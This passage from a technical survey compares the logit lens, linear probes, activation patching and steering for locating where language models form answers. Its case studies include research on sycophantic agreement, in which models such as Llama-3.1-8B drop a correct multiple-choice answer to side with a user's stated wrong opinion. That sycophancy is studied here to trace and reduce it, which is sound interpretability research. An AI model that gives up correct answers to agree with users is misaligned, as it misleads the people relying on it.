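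A frozen probe also has to read the same token position in both conditions. Kumarappan and Mujoo fitted a related classifier just after the words "The correct answer is (", then applied it to prompts that lacked this ending. It put 43–49% of the activations closer to the wrong answer in all 16 conditions, so the kind of pressure appeared to make no difference. After they refitted it at the right position, the share ranged from 8% when none of four other models argued for the wrong answer to 68% when all four did.

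Patching located the effect of the pressure in the middle layers. Under pressure from the three named models, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.76. Restoring the final token's activation from the unpressured run had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but recovered 0.29 of that loss at layer 14 and 0.67 by layer 16. The logit lens began to favour the wrong letter consistently at layer 17.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to remove the average effect of the pressure by subtracting four times the average difference between pressured and unpressured activations at layer 25. The probability of the wrong answer that the other models had argued for fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 10.5. The other 22 points went to the two remaining wrong answers, about 11 each, so the intervention weakened the push towards one wrong answer without favouring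 the right answer over the other two.

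## What to conclude when the methods disagree

When a probe, the logit lens and patching place the same answer at different layers, the gap may reflect how the model works or a mismatch between the measurements. A researcher should therefore first check that the labels, prompts, token positions and procedures match. Basu and colleagues, for example, use "patching" to mean adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, which is steering. Their formula for the logit lens also leaves out the final normalisation, whose learned scale can change the ranking of the tokens.

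### The probe finds the answer but the lens does not

When a probe finds the answer but the logit lens doesn't, the usual explanation is that the model stores the answer in a direction that the unembedding doesn't read. But the signal may also be too weak for the lens to show, the probe may have computed the answer from information about the input, or the model may be about to output something else. In late layers, the lens shows what the model is about to output, so on questions the model gets wrong, the lens will usually show a wrong answer.

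In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) attributes counting errors to misaligned directions. In the main experiments, Garcia gave Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, passages that mentioned cats and other animals, then asked how many cats there were. Garcia used a linear regression to predict the count from the average activation over the tokens that mention cats. Garcia also applied the logit lens to that average and to the last token, and scored the lens as correct if the true count ranked first among the numbers 1 to 20.

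| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average over cat tokens | $R^2$ of 0.977 at layer 0 and 0.997 at the best layer |
| Lens on the average over cat tokens | 23.4% correct at the best layer (21) |
| Lens on the last token | 41.6% correct at the best layer (26) |
| Lens on the last token at the final layer | 38.6% correct |
| Cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the unembedding rows for numbers | At most 0.032 at any layer, compared with 0.013 for random directions |

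Garcia describes the difference between 0.997 and 23.4% as a fourfold gap, but $R^2$ and accuracy are on different scales. The counts were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, all equally common, so their variance is about 14.5. At an $R^2$ of 0.997, the probe's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding the prediction gives the right count 98% of the time. At layer 0, the standard deviation is 0.58 and rounding gives the right count only 61% of the time. There is still a gap between the probe and the lens, but the layer-0 result is much less impressive than its $R^2$ suggests.

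The model also never produces the average over cat tokens as an activation, and the researcher has to find the cats to calculate it. Garcia therefore trained another probe on the last token, using counts from 1 to 9. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.993 at layer 2, and rounding gave the right count 96% of the time. This addresses the objection about position, but it does not show that the model has counted by layer 2. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over a 50-token passage would pick up a signal proportional to the share of tokens that are "cat", which rises steadily with the count. A network with random weights might do something similar, so it would be a useful control.

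### Do misaligned directions explain the counting errors?

The low cosine similarity is central to Garcia's argument, but it also occurs when the model counts well. On more varied passages, such as a story about seeing dogs in a park, Qwen3-8B gave the right count 88.7% of the time, yet the similarity was only 0.015. If the unembedding can't decode a direction in an early layer, the model can still answer correctly as long as later layers convert that direction into one the unembedding can decode.

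Comparing the probe's direction with whole rows of the unembedding is also a poor test of whether the output layer can read a count. To choose the digit closest to an estimate $x$, the output layer could give each digit $k$ the score

$$z_k = kx - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

The row for 9 would then need nine times as much of the count direction as the row for 1, so the differences between rows matter more than the rows themselves. In Qwen3-8B, the digit rows have an average cosine similarity of 0.735 with one another, and the part they share has no effect on which digit gets the highest logit. A better test would compare the differences between rows with a count direction computed from the average difference between activations for different counts, since the logits respond to changes in the activation and not to the probe's weights. Garcia's version of that direction had a similarity of 0.038 with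 the rows, about three times the random baseline. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a similarity of 0.115.

The answer position is also a problem. The model was not about to give a number at the last token of the prompt, since a non-digit token had the highest logit there on all 600 test prompts. In the chat format, it usually began with its reasoning, and it reached 91% accuracy by the end of its response. Applying the lens just before the digit that the model eventually writes would be a fairer test.

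Garcia tried to locate the fault by retraining parts of the model. One intervention retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9. The other used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights, to change how the attention blocks select and carry information.

| Intervention | Weights trained | Accuracy when choosing among nine digits | Accuracy in free generation |
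|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit rows | 36,864 | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrained attention | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 83.1% |

On three other tasks (counting characters, adding and finding the length of a list), retraining the digit rows gave 98–100% accuracy when the model could choose only among digits. But because the rest of the model stays fixed, training these rows is the same as fitting a nine-way linear probe to the final activation. The high accuracy shows that the answer can be decoded from that activation, but not that the original rows caused the errors.

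Accuracy in free generation was 0% because the model began with phrases like "Let's see, I need to count" and ran out of tokens before giving a number. When Garcia allowed it to generate only digits, accuracy was 59.2%. The new rows therefore still worked, but they could not make the model answer with a digit, and Garcia does not claim that they fix free generation.

Retraining attention did fix it, and the lens's accuracy at the final layer rose from 9.3% to 71.8%. But training millions of weights can create a new route to the answer instead of repairing the old one. In a comparison using a single random seed, the intervention that helped the model most did not make the count most readable to the lens. Retraining the MLP blocks gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, but the lens still ranked the right digit 3,384th. Retraining attention gave 63.5% accuracy and a rank of 9.

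Two further results add little. Adding 100 to the logit of whichever digit the probe predicted gave 98.7% accuracy, but this just makes the model output the probe's prediction. A tuned lens performed at chance, but it is trained to match the model's final activation, so we shouldn't expect it to reveal an answer the model doesn't give.

Patching would test more directly whether the model uses the count the probe decodes. A researcher could copy the last-token activation from the model's run on a passage with three cats into its run on a passage with seven, first in full and then only along the probe's direction. If the output moves towards 3, later layers use the count, even if the model gets both passages wrong. If it doesn't move, the probe may be decoding a by-product of processing the passage.

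### The same gap in video models

*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about videos. The researchers showed LLaVA-Video-7B a shape moving left, right, up or down and asked it to choose the direction from four options. A probe on the last token before the answer identified the direction with 95.3% accuracy, but the model chose correctly only 27.6% of the time, and the logit lens's accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike in the counting study, the model was about to answer at this position.

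However, the probe predicted the direction, while the lens had to rank the correct letter first, and the order of the options changed from question to question. A model that had recognised the movement but not yet matched it to a letter would produce the same result. Lee and colleagues changed the answer format to test whether the letters caused the result.

| Answer format | Probe accuracy for direction | Model accuracy |
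|---|---|---|
| Letters | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| Direction words as options | 92.3% | 27.8% |
| Open-ended answer | 93.3% | 19.7% |

Converting the direction into a letter therefore can't be the whole problem. The next step is to apply the lens to the words "left", "right", "up" and "down", so that both methods use the same labels. In the letter format, training a probe to predict the correct letter would also make the labels match.

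After training on 100,000 questions about simple synthetic videos, the model answered 99.7% of new questions of that kind correctly, and the lens's accuracy rose to match the probe's in the final layers. On videos with real objects and backgrounds, the probe was still 12.1 percentage points more accurate than the model. The average activation for each direction pointed almost the same way in both kinds of video, but the direction signal was weaker in the realistic ones. A probe can use larger weights to compensate for a weak signal, which the unembedding can't do because its weights are fixed.

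Lee and colleagues strengthened the signal to its usual size and recovered up to 15.5 points. Their method used the true direction of each video to choose which signal to strengthen, so it also gave the model information about the right answer. Strengthening all four directions by the same factor, without using the label, would be a better test of whether the signal was merely too weak.

### How much a silent lens means

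*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and uses the model's output to read what the activation contains. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the lens missed it. The reverse never happened at middle layers and happened in 1.5% of cases at the final layers.

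The paper concludes that the lens gives a lower bound on how often the model has reached the answer. That is reasonable if Patchscopes is right in the cases where it finds an answer and the lens doesn't. But Patchscopes runs the activation through more of the model, which may finish a calculation that was incomplete at the original layer, so the measurement itself may produce some of the extra answers.

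### The probe succeeds first, then patching, then the lens

In a forum discussion about multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B, the three methods gave results in a clear order. The model writes the answer to a problem like $7 \times 24 = 168$ one digit at a time, so each digit has its own answer position. The experiments were informal, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team patched the residual stream at each layer, using activations either from a single source problem or averaged over many problems with the same digit or product. When patched at layer 20 of 28, the model very rarely gave the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24 and then levelled off. The logit lens had barely begun to favour the digit by layer 24. The original poster then trained a probe at each layer. The layer 20 probe predicted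 the digit with 50.8% accuracy, and the right digit was among its top three guesses about 90% of the time.

The factors give partial information about a product even without multiplication. In $7 \times 24$, one factor is even and neither is divisible by 5, so the last digit must be 2, 4, 6 or 8. If those are equally likely, three guesses include the right one 75% of the time. The rough sizes of the factors also narrow down the first digit, since the product must be close to $7 \times 25 = 175$. Attention can bring these facts to the answer position in early layers, and the probe can learn how they relate to the digit. The probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, which suggests that much of the information it used was about the factors.

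To check this, the researcher could train the probe on some pairs of factors and test it on others. They could also examine the probe's wrong guesses. If these usually have the right parity, for instance, the probe may be using properties of the factors rather than a digit the model has already computed.

The digit may also be complete at layer 20, but later attention heads read the original factors again and overwrite the patch. Blocking the answer position from reading the factors after layer 20 would test this. If the patched digit then appeared, the activation must have contained enough information to produce it, although the remaining layers might still have done some of the arithmetic.

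The averaged patches help to distinguish a digit from the factors used to compute it. If patching in an activation averaged over many problems whose answers end in 8 makes the model write 8, the activation probably carries something close to the digit itself, because averaging obscures the individual factors. The rise over layers 22 to 24 is therefore better evidence of when the digit forms than the probe's score at layer 20.

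The logit lens may show the digit late because earlier layers represent it in different coordinates from the output layer. A Jacobian lens could test this without new training, since *jspace-lenses* provides ready-made ones for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the Jacobian lens shows the digit by layer 24, the logit lens was late because it leaves out the conversion that later layers usually perform.

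One tool uses a copy of the model to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of layer 20 contained arithmetic problems whose results matched the relevant digit of Qwen's answer 90.5% of the time. The probe's much lower accuracy suggests that the tool did some of the arithmetic itself. Patchscopes might do the same.

### Patching works before the lens shows the answer

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found that patching and the logit lens pointed to different layers on multiple-choice questions. The experimenters took two versions of a question with the options in different orders, so that the correct letter changed, and patched the last token's activation from one into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 24 or later changed the letter the model chose. Under the logit lens, the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29.

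The paper suggests that the model needs a few layers to turn the information at layer 24 into a higher score for a letter. Based on patches between prompts with different symbols, layer 24 may encode the correct option's position in the list, and layer 29 the symbol to write. When the source prompt labelled its options Q, Z, R and X, patching strongly favoured the new symbol only from layer 29. The same layer stood out when the symbols changed between letters and numbers but the correct option stayed in the same position.

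The lens results fit this account. On the Q, Z, R and X prompts, the lens first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not options, and then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29. For such a question, the model may compute the option at layer 24 and its symbol only later. A researcher could check this by training separate probes for the option's place and its symbol. If the symbol is decodable at layer 24 on prompts with new symbols, the lens probably detects it late because it reads every layer in the final layer's coordinates. If only the place is decodable, the model has probably not computed the symbol yet.

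The conclusion also depends on which score is used. At layer 29, the attention and MLP blocks both raised the correct letter's logit, but the MLP block raised the other letters' logits by about as much, so only attention widened the gap between the correct letter and the others. Someone who tracked only the correct letter's logit would wrongly conclude that the MLP block also helped select the answer.

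### The lens shows the answer but patching one component doesn't change it

Several components can contribute to the same answer, so replacing one may not change the output. Suppose only three attention heads affect the answer, and each adds +2 to the Rome logit minus the Paris logit in the source run and −2 in the destination run. Patching one head from the source run into the destination run, with the other two unchanged, raises the difference from −6 to −2, so the model still favors Paris.

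| Heads patched | Logit difference | Recovery | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.00 | Paris |
| One | −2 | 0.33 | Paris |
| Two | +2 | 0.67 | Rome |
| Three | +6 | 1.00 | Rome |

If the researcher counts only changed answers, each head appears to have no effect. The recovery score shows that each contributes a third of the difference. If later components compensate for the patch, even the recovery score will be too low.

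The natural next step is to patch the whole residual-stream vector at the layer and position where the lens shows the answer. If this changes the output, the activation contains something the model uses, and patching groups of components can show where it came from. The lens can help choose the groups, because a researcher can apply it to each head's output separately. In Olmo, this showed that between one and four heads per layer contributed noticeably to the letters. But a single head accounted for the patching effect at layer 24, so an answer may depend on one head at one stage and several at another.

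If patching the whole vector has no effect either, the lens may be showing an output bias that both runs share. Alternatively, later layers may cancel what the lens displays, or bring in enough information from other positions to outweigh it.

### The lens shows the answer but a probe misses it

When a lens detects an answer that a probe misses and there are only two candidate answers, the lens is usually detecting an output bias, or the probe was trained poorly or on different labels. With an open vocabulary, the two methods may be measuring different things. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 factual errors by the language model Minerva-7B. The Jacobian lens detected the true answer in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21. A linear probe detected it in 14 cases at a layer within the range the study examined, and in 18 at its best layer overall.

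The probe and the lenses had different tasks. The probe had learned to distinguish true premises from false ones, with 77% accuracy, while the lenses were used to look for a particular word. The sample is also small. The difference between 25 and 14 is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.013$), but the difference between the two lenses could be ($p = 0.125$). Researchers making this kind of comparison should also count how often the lens shows an equally plausible wrong answer, because searching many layers gives any related word several chances to appear.

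The Jacobian lens was better than the logit lens at detecting the true answer, but its directions were no better for intervening on the error, so the best method for detecting an answer isn't necessarily the best for changing it.

### Predicting where steering will work

A probe can also succeed at a layer where steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested whether the logit lens better predicts where steering works. For each layer, it measured how often the lens ranked the correct token first in the vocabulary. It then steered the model with the difference between average activations for two groups of prompts and recorded how much the target token's probability rose. In each of five models, the lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 across 23 or 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia.

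In Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004. Steering at the logit lens's best layer raised it by 0.350, the largest increase at any layer. The difference was much smaller for arithmetic (0.113 against 0.130), so a probe's best layer is sometimes a reasonable choice.

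The lens predicts steering well because both depend on the unembedding. If later layers pass an added vector $d$ through unchanged, then, ignoring normalisation, the logit of token $t$ changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot d$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding. Steering is therefore likely to work where the difference between concepts already points towards the right output token. This also explains why the original logit lens chose better layers than the tuned lens for four of five kinds of prompt. The tuned lens includes a learned conversion that does not apply when a vector goes straight to the output.

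According to the paper, a concept is encoded nonlinearly when a small neural network can recover the right token but the logit lens can't. The linear probe's high accuracy at those layers makes this doubtful. The concept may be linearly decodable but not yet in a form that the unembedding matrix maps to the right token.

The correlation is also partly due to concepts with a lens accuracy near zero, which almost never respond to steering. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84–0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. For odd and even numbers, lens accuracy reached a reasonable 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because the difference between the two groups did not point towards the word "odd".

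The study is limited evidence of where an answer forms, because it shows where an added vector can change the output, and that may be several layers after the model has computed its own answer. In one demonstration, steering Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris worked at layer 22 and failed at layer 13, but the model may already have computed London by layer 13.

### Patterns, explanations and next tests

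The table assumes that the researcher has already matched the labels and token positions.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe succeeds but the lens fails | The answer is in a different direction, the signal is weak, or the probe works out the answer from the input | Compare the probe with an input-only baseline and an untrained network, try a Jacobian lens, then patch along the probe's direction |
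| The probe succeeds first, then patching, then the lens | The probe uses ingredients of the answer, or later attention overwrites early patches | Test the probe on new combinations of inputs, patch with averages that share only the answer, and block later attention to the inputs |
| Patching works before the lens shows the answer | The model has chosen an option but not its symbol, or the lens uses the wrong coordinates | Patch between prompts with different symbols, and train separate probes for the option and the symbol |
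| The lens succeeds but patching one component fails | Several components carry the answer, later ones compensate, or both runs contain the same push | Patch the whole residual stream, then groups of components, and check that the lens reading changes with the prompt |
| The lens succeeds but the probe fails | The lens detects an output bias, or the probe has too little training data | Balance the answers, then score the lens on the probe's own test set |
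| The probe succeeds but steering fails | The model doesn't use the direction, the direction is not output-ready, or one fixed vector is too crude | Check the lens at that layer, patch between matched prompts, and compare steering with random vectors |

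## Using the three methods together on one task

When a researcher runs the three methods on the same prompts, each can rule out explanations that the others leave open. Two 2026 studies show this, one about models that give in to a user's wrong opinion and one about how models choose a letter on multiple-choice questions.

### The procedure

It makes sense to start with the cheap measurements, because they narrow the search for the expensive ones.

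| Step | What it adds | Cost | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the label, the pair of prompts and a control pair | A definition of "the answer" | A few runs per question for screening | Too few questions pass the screening |
| 2. Apply the logit lens at every layer | The layer where the answer becomes output-ready | Almost nothing, once the activations are saved | The lens favours the same answer on every prompt |
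| 3. Train probes at every layer and likely position, with baselines | Signals that the output layer can't read | Thousands of small fits, but no new runs | The probes don't beat their baselines |
| 4. Patch the residual stream by layer and position | The places that the output depends on | One run per layer, position and prompt pair | Patching after the last layer doesn't reproduce the source answer |
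| 5. Patch single attention heads | The components that carry the signal | One run per head and prompt pair | The claim is only about layers |
| 6. Patch along the probe's direction, then repeat on new prompts | Whether the decoded signal itself affects the output | One run per direction and prompt pair | Random directions work equally well |

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran most of this sequence on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Screening took up to ten runs per question, and every analysis finished within four hours on a single 48 GB graphics card. Searching for heads takes a lot of compute in larger models because they have more heads to test. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, and the 70B version has 5,120. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) patched heads one at a time in models of up to 8 billion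 parameters, but patched a whole group of candidate heads at once in models of 32 billion or more.

How many steps are needed depends on the claim. To claim only that the answer is output-ready by layer 17, a researcher can stop after step 2, provided the lens reading changes with the correct answer. Finding nothing with the lens or a probe is a poor reason to stop, because patching can still reveal an effect. It is more reasonable to stop when patching the full vector has no effect. If patching a single direction at the same place then seems to have an effect, the subspace illusion is a likely explanation.

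When an intervention doesn't change the model's answer, researchers also need to check that the method can change it at all. Han and colleagues planned such a check in advance. They steered the model towards a different candidate at the answer position, where a working method should have had an effect, but none of 400 answers changed. They therefore called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion from it either way.

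### A user's wrong opinion

Chen and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. They began with 2,476 four-option questions on science, medicine and engineering, and compared three versions of each. The table shows two of the options for a question whose correct answer is helium.

| Version | Second option | Fourth option | User's opinion | Correct letter | Model's letter |
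|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | B. Hydrogen | D. Helium | none | D | D |
| Opinion | B. Hydrogen | D. Helium | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B |
| Label-swapped | D. Hydrogen | B. Helium | none | B | B |

Every prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter.

A question stayed in the study only if the model answered the plain version correctly and still chose the right answer when the experimenters swapped its letter, or its text, with that of each wrong option. At least one wrong opinion also had to change the model's preference. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32.8% of the questions that passed the other tests met this condition. The results therefore describe only questions on which a wrong opinion can change the model's preference.

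The logit lens at the last token gave each of the four letters a probability of about 25% up to layer 16. From layer 17, the letter with the highest probability was the correct one on plain prompts and the user's on opinion prompts. From the lens alone, the opinion appears to take effect at layer 17.

Chen and colleagues then copied the last token's residual-stream vector from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, and calculated the recovery score. In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, which agrees with the lens. In the opinion run, recovery began to rise around layer 12. Something that affects the answer is therefore present at the last token about five layers before the lens shows any letter.

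### Why the label-swapped prompt matters

Without the label-swapped prompt, the rise at layer 12 could mean either that the opinion had reached the last token or that the model had already chosen a letter and stored it in a form the lens can't decode.

Both patching experiments use the same source run and the same token, and test whether patching turns the model's "B" back into "D". If the model had already chosen its letter by layer 12, recovery should have risen there in both experiments. It rose there only when the prompt contained an opinion, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the early signal carries the opinion and that the model retrieves the letter later.

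The flat curve is good evidence that the last token doesn't yet carry the letter at layer 12, but the control can't rule out that the token already carries the winning option's place in the list. Helium is the fourth option in both the plain and the label-swapped prompts, so the information "fourth option" would be the same in both runs, and patching it would change nothing.

A stronger control would swap the text of two options and leave the letters where they are, which changes both the letter and the position of the right answer. Chen and colleagues used such prompts for screening. If patching into these prompts also had an effect from layer 12, the early signal would not be specific to opinions.

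### From layers to heads

Chen and colleagues next patched each attention head's output at the last token. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that restored the plain answer on opinion prompts also tended to restore it on label-swapped prompts (a correlation of 0.85 across heads). In layers 0 to 16, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads, which they call the opinion heads, had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion.

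They trained probes on the outputs of these heads and compared each probe with the average of 20 probes trained on shuffled labels. The user's letter was strongly decodable on opinion prompts, but the correct letter was not, and neither was strongly decodable on plain prompts. The fourth option is always D on plain prompts, so a probe could have succeeded there by reading the option's position. The result on plain prompts therefore partly fills the gap left by the label-swapped control, but it covers only heads selected for their effect on opinion prompts. Probing the whole residual stream at the last token in layers 12 to 16 would be a fuller test.

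When probing for the correct letter on opinion prompts, a shuffled-label baseline is too easy to beat. The user's letter is always wrong, so a probe that reads only the opinion can rule out one of the four letters and be right about 33% of the time, while the shuffled baseline would be about 25% with balanced labels. A small lead over that baseline would not show that the heads carry the correct answer.

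The screening left only opinion prompts on which the model adopted the user's letter, so a probe for the user's opinion is also a probe for the model's answer. Questions on which the model did not adopt the user's letter would separate the two. If that letter can still be decoded from the early heads when the model answers correctly, those heads carry the user's opinion rather than the model's upcoming answer.

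Interventions gave stronger evidence. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Chen and colleagues also set heads' outputs to zero, which removes everything a head contributes, not just the part that varies with the opinion. Zeroing one head raised accuracy on opinion prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. Because of the screening, accuracy started at 0% on opinion prompts and 100% on plain ones, so any disturbance could only raise accuracy on opinion prompts and lower it on plain ones. Zeroing randomly chosen early heads would show how much of the gain is specific to the opinion heads.

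### How far the result held

An early opinion signal followed by a later choice of letter also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. Chen and colleagues defined the boundary as the last layer where median recovery on label-swapped prompts stayed below 0.1. Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same boundary layers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
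| Number of layers | 32 | 32 | 42 |
| Boundary layer, counting from 0 | 16 | 17 | 27 |
| First layer where the lens gives the correct letter more than 40% | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Agreement left after restoring early heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
| Largest gain on opinion prompts from zeroing one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |

The claim that only a few heads carry the opinion is weaker outside Llama. In Gemma, bringing agreement down to 13.1% required restoring 20 heads.

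Chen and colleagues used new prompts to test whether the heads respond to opinions in general or only to a letter in a particular sentence. In Llama, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same when the questions had free-form answers, when the user stated the opinion in a second message, and when the user described the option without using any of its words (for hydrogen, "the lightest and most abundant element"). When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Some of the heads specific to this kind of pushback appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Mistral showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues left Gemma out because it changed its answer so rarely under this pushback that only 12 examples were usable.

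They also tested whether the heads carry an answer or a pointer to one. They copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated question and measured whether the source question's wrong answer became more likely. Copying from the late heads raised its probability substantially, and copying from the opinion heads raised it about a fifth as much. An opinion head therefore seems to carry something closer to "the option the user named", which the model has to match to an answer using the rest of the prompt. This would also explain why the lens can't decode it.

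### Why an earlier study placed the shift in late layers

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the same Llama model on the same kind of question. Its logit lens readings were similar, and the scores for the user's letter and the correct letter diverged around layers 16 to 19. It concluded that user opinions override the model's knowledge in late layers.

Their patching experiment could not have revealed an earlier signal, because they patched only one layer. They chose the layer where the lens distributions for plain and opinion prompts differed most, which in Llama was layer 32, the last one. Copying the plain activation into the opinion run reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But a patch after the last layer largely reproduces the source run's output by design. Llama agreed with the user on 46–49% of questions when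 the user stated an opinion and a level of expertise, so 47% is about what we would expect from copying the final state of an opinion run. The experiment confirms that the output depends on the last layer, but provides little evidence about where the opinion first affects the computation.

The two studies therefore agree on when the letters diverge. The later study also includes a sweep over layers, which found the earlier effect, and a control that helps explain it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* fits the later account. In its Llama-3 model, the head with the strongest effect on the answer was in layer 17, and shallower heads that read persuasive keywords influenced which option that head attended to.

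Pandey's study shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Pandey looked for heads whose output differed between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with a correct one. Both kinds of prompt contain an opinion, so the comparison isolates whether the opinion is true. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while silencing Chen and colleagues' heads lowered it. The two studies used different models and prompts, but their results are compatible if Pandey's heads help detect false statements and Chen and colleagues' heads carry what the user said. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation.

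### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

Wong and colleagues examined earlier token positions as well as the last one. In January 2026 they reported tests of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 elementary and middle-school science questions and on an artificial task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it. Each prompt lists four options and ends with "Answer: (".

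They trained four-way probes to identify the winning option at the line break after the last option and at each token of the answer prefix. At the line break, the probes could reliably identify the winner from the middle layers, before the model had read the word "Answer". In the answer prefix, probe accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply.

In the training prompts, the winner's place and its letter always match, so these probes could have learned either. Wong and colleagues separated the two by reassigning the letters at random while leaving the options in the same order. They then tested the probes, without retraining them, against both the place and the letter.

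| Correct label on the relettered prompts | Probe after the last option | Probe in the answer prefix |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's new letter | Fails at every layer | Rises late and approaches perfect accuracy |
| The winner's place in the list | Succeeds in the middle layers | Fails near the point where the model answers |

The probe after the last option had learned the winning option's place, and the late-layer probe in the answer prefix had learned its letter. This is good evidence that the models identify the winning option before they work out which letter to write. It also makes Chen and colleagues' interpretation more plausible. Even on the original prompts, where place and letter match, the winner was hard to decode from the answer prefix until late layers, so little information about its place seems to reach the prefix early, at least in these two models.

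### Patching along a probe's direction

To test whether a model uses what a probe decodes, a researcher can patch only the part of the activation that the probe reads. Let $\hat{w}$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The product $\hat{w} \cdot h$ is the activation's coordinate along that direction. The patch replaces the destination's coordinate with the source's:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{destination}} + (\hat{w} \cdot h_{\text{source}} - \hat{w} \cdot h_{\text{destination}})\,\hat{w}$$

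The two-number example of the subspace illusion used the same operation. It leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat{w}$ unchanged, so it is the smallest edit that gives the destination the source's coordinate along $\hat{w}$.

A four-way probe has four weight vectors. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space they span, the equivalent patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{destination}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{destination}})$$

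Wong and colleagues first used the one-direction patch. They trained a probe at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. When trained on the science questions, the probe also ranked the options perfectly on the colour task across the middle and late layers. They then patched the probe's direction between prompts that swapped either the right answer's letter or its text with another option's.

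The options in such a pair can be matched by text or by letter. Suppose the source prompt has "A. white, B. grey", the destination has "A. grey, B. white", and white is correct in both. Matching by text copies the source's value for white into white in the destination. Matching by letter copies the value for A, which is correct in the source, into A in the destination, where it is wrong. The scores are like recovery scores, but they use only the logit of the source run's answer.

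| Model | What the prompts swap | Direction, matched by text | Direction, matched by letter | Full vector, matched by text | Full vector, matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Text | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The correctness signal transfers well only when the letters match, and Wong and colleagues infer from this that it is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that only matching by letter marks a wrong option as correct. When the text matches, the patch replaces one correct option's value with another's, so we should expect almost no change. The scores of 0.38 to 0.87 are evidence that the models use this signal when they answer, but they don't show that it is tied to a letter.

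When the options' text moved in Llama, patching one direction scored 0.75, while patching the full vector scored only 0.18. Wong and colleagues suggest that the full vector also brings in details of the source option that conflict with the new context. Their explanation is reasonable, but a direction that outperforms the whole activation can also be a sign of the subspace illusion, so a comparison with random directions would be useful.

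The four-way patch, by contrast, had almost no effect after the last option, although the winner was decodable there, and a large effect at the final "(". When the text has moved between prompts, the null result is evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the place signal at that one token. It is uninformative when only the letters differ, because the winner's place is then the same in both runs. The model may instead read the separate correctness marks after each option. This would fit *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, in which a signal stored at the options' own tokens controls which option the decision heads copy.

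### Choosing a direction that the model uses

The most accurate probe may give the worst direction to patch. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for linear regression. If we describe activations using uncorrelated directions, the weight that a probe gives to one of them is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation penalty and $n$ is the number of examples.

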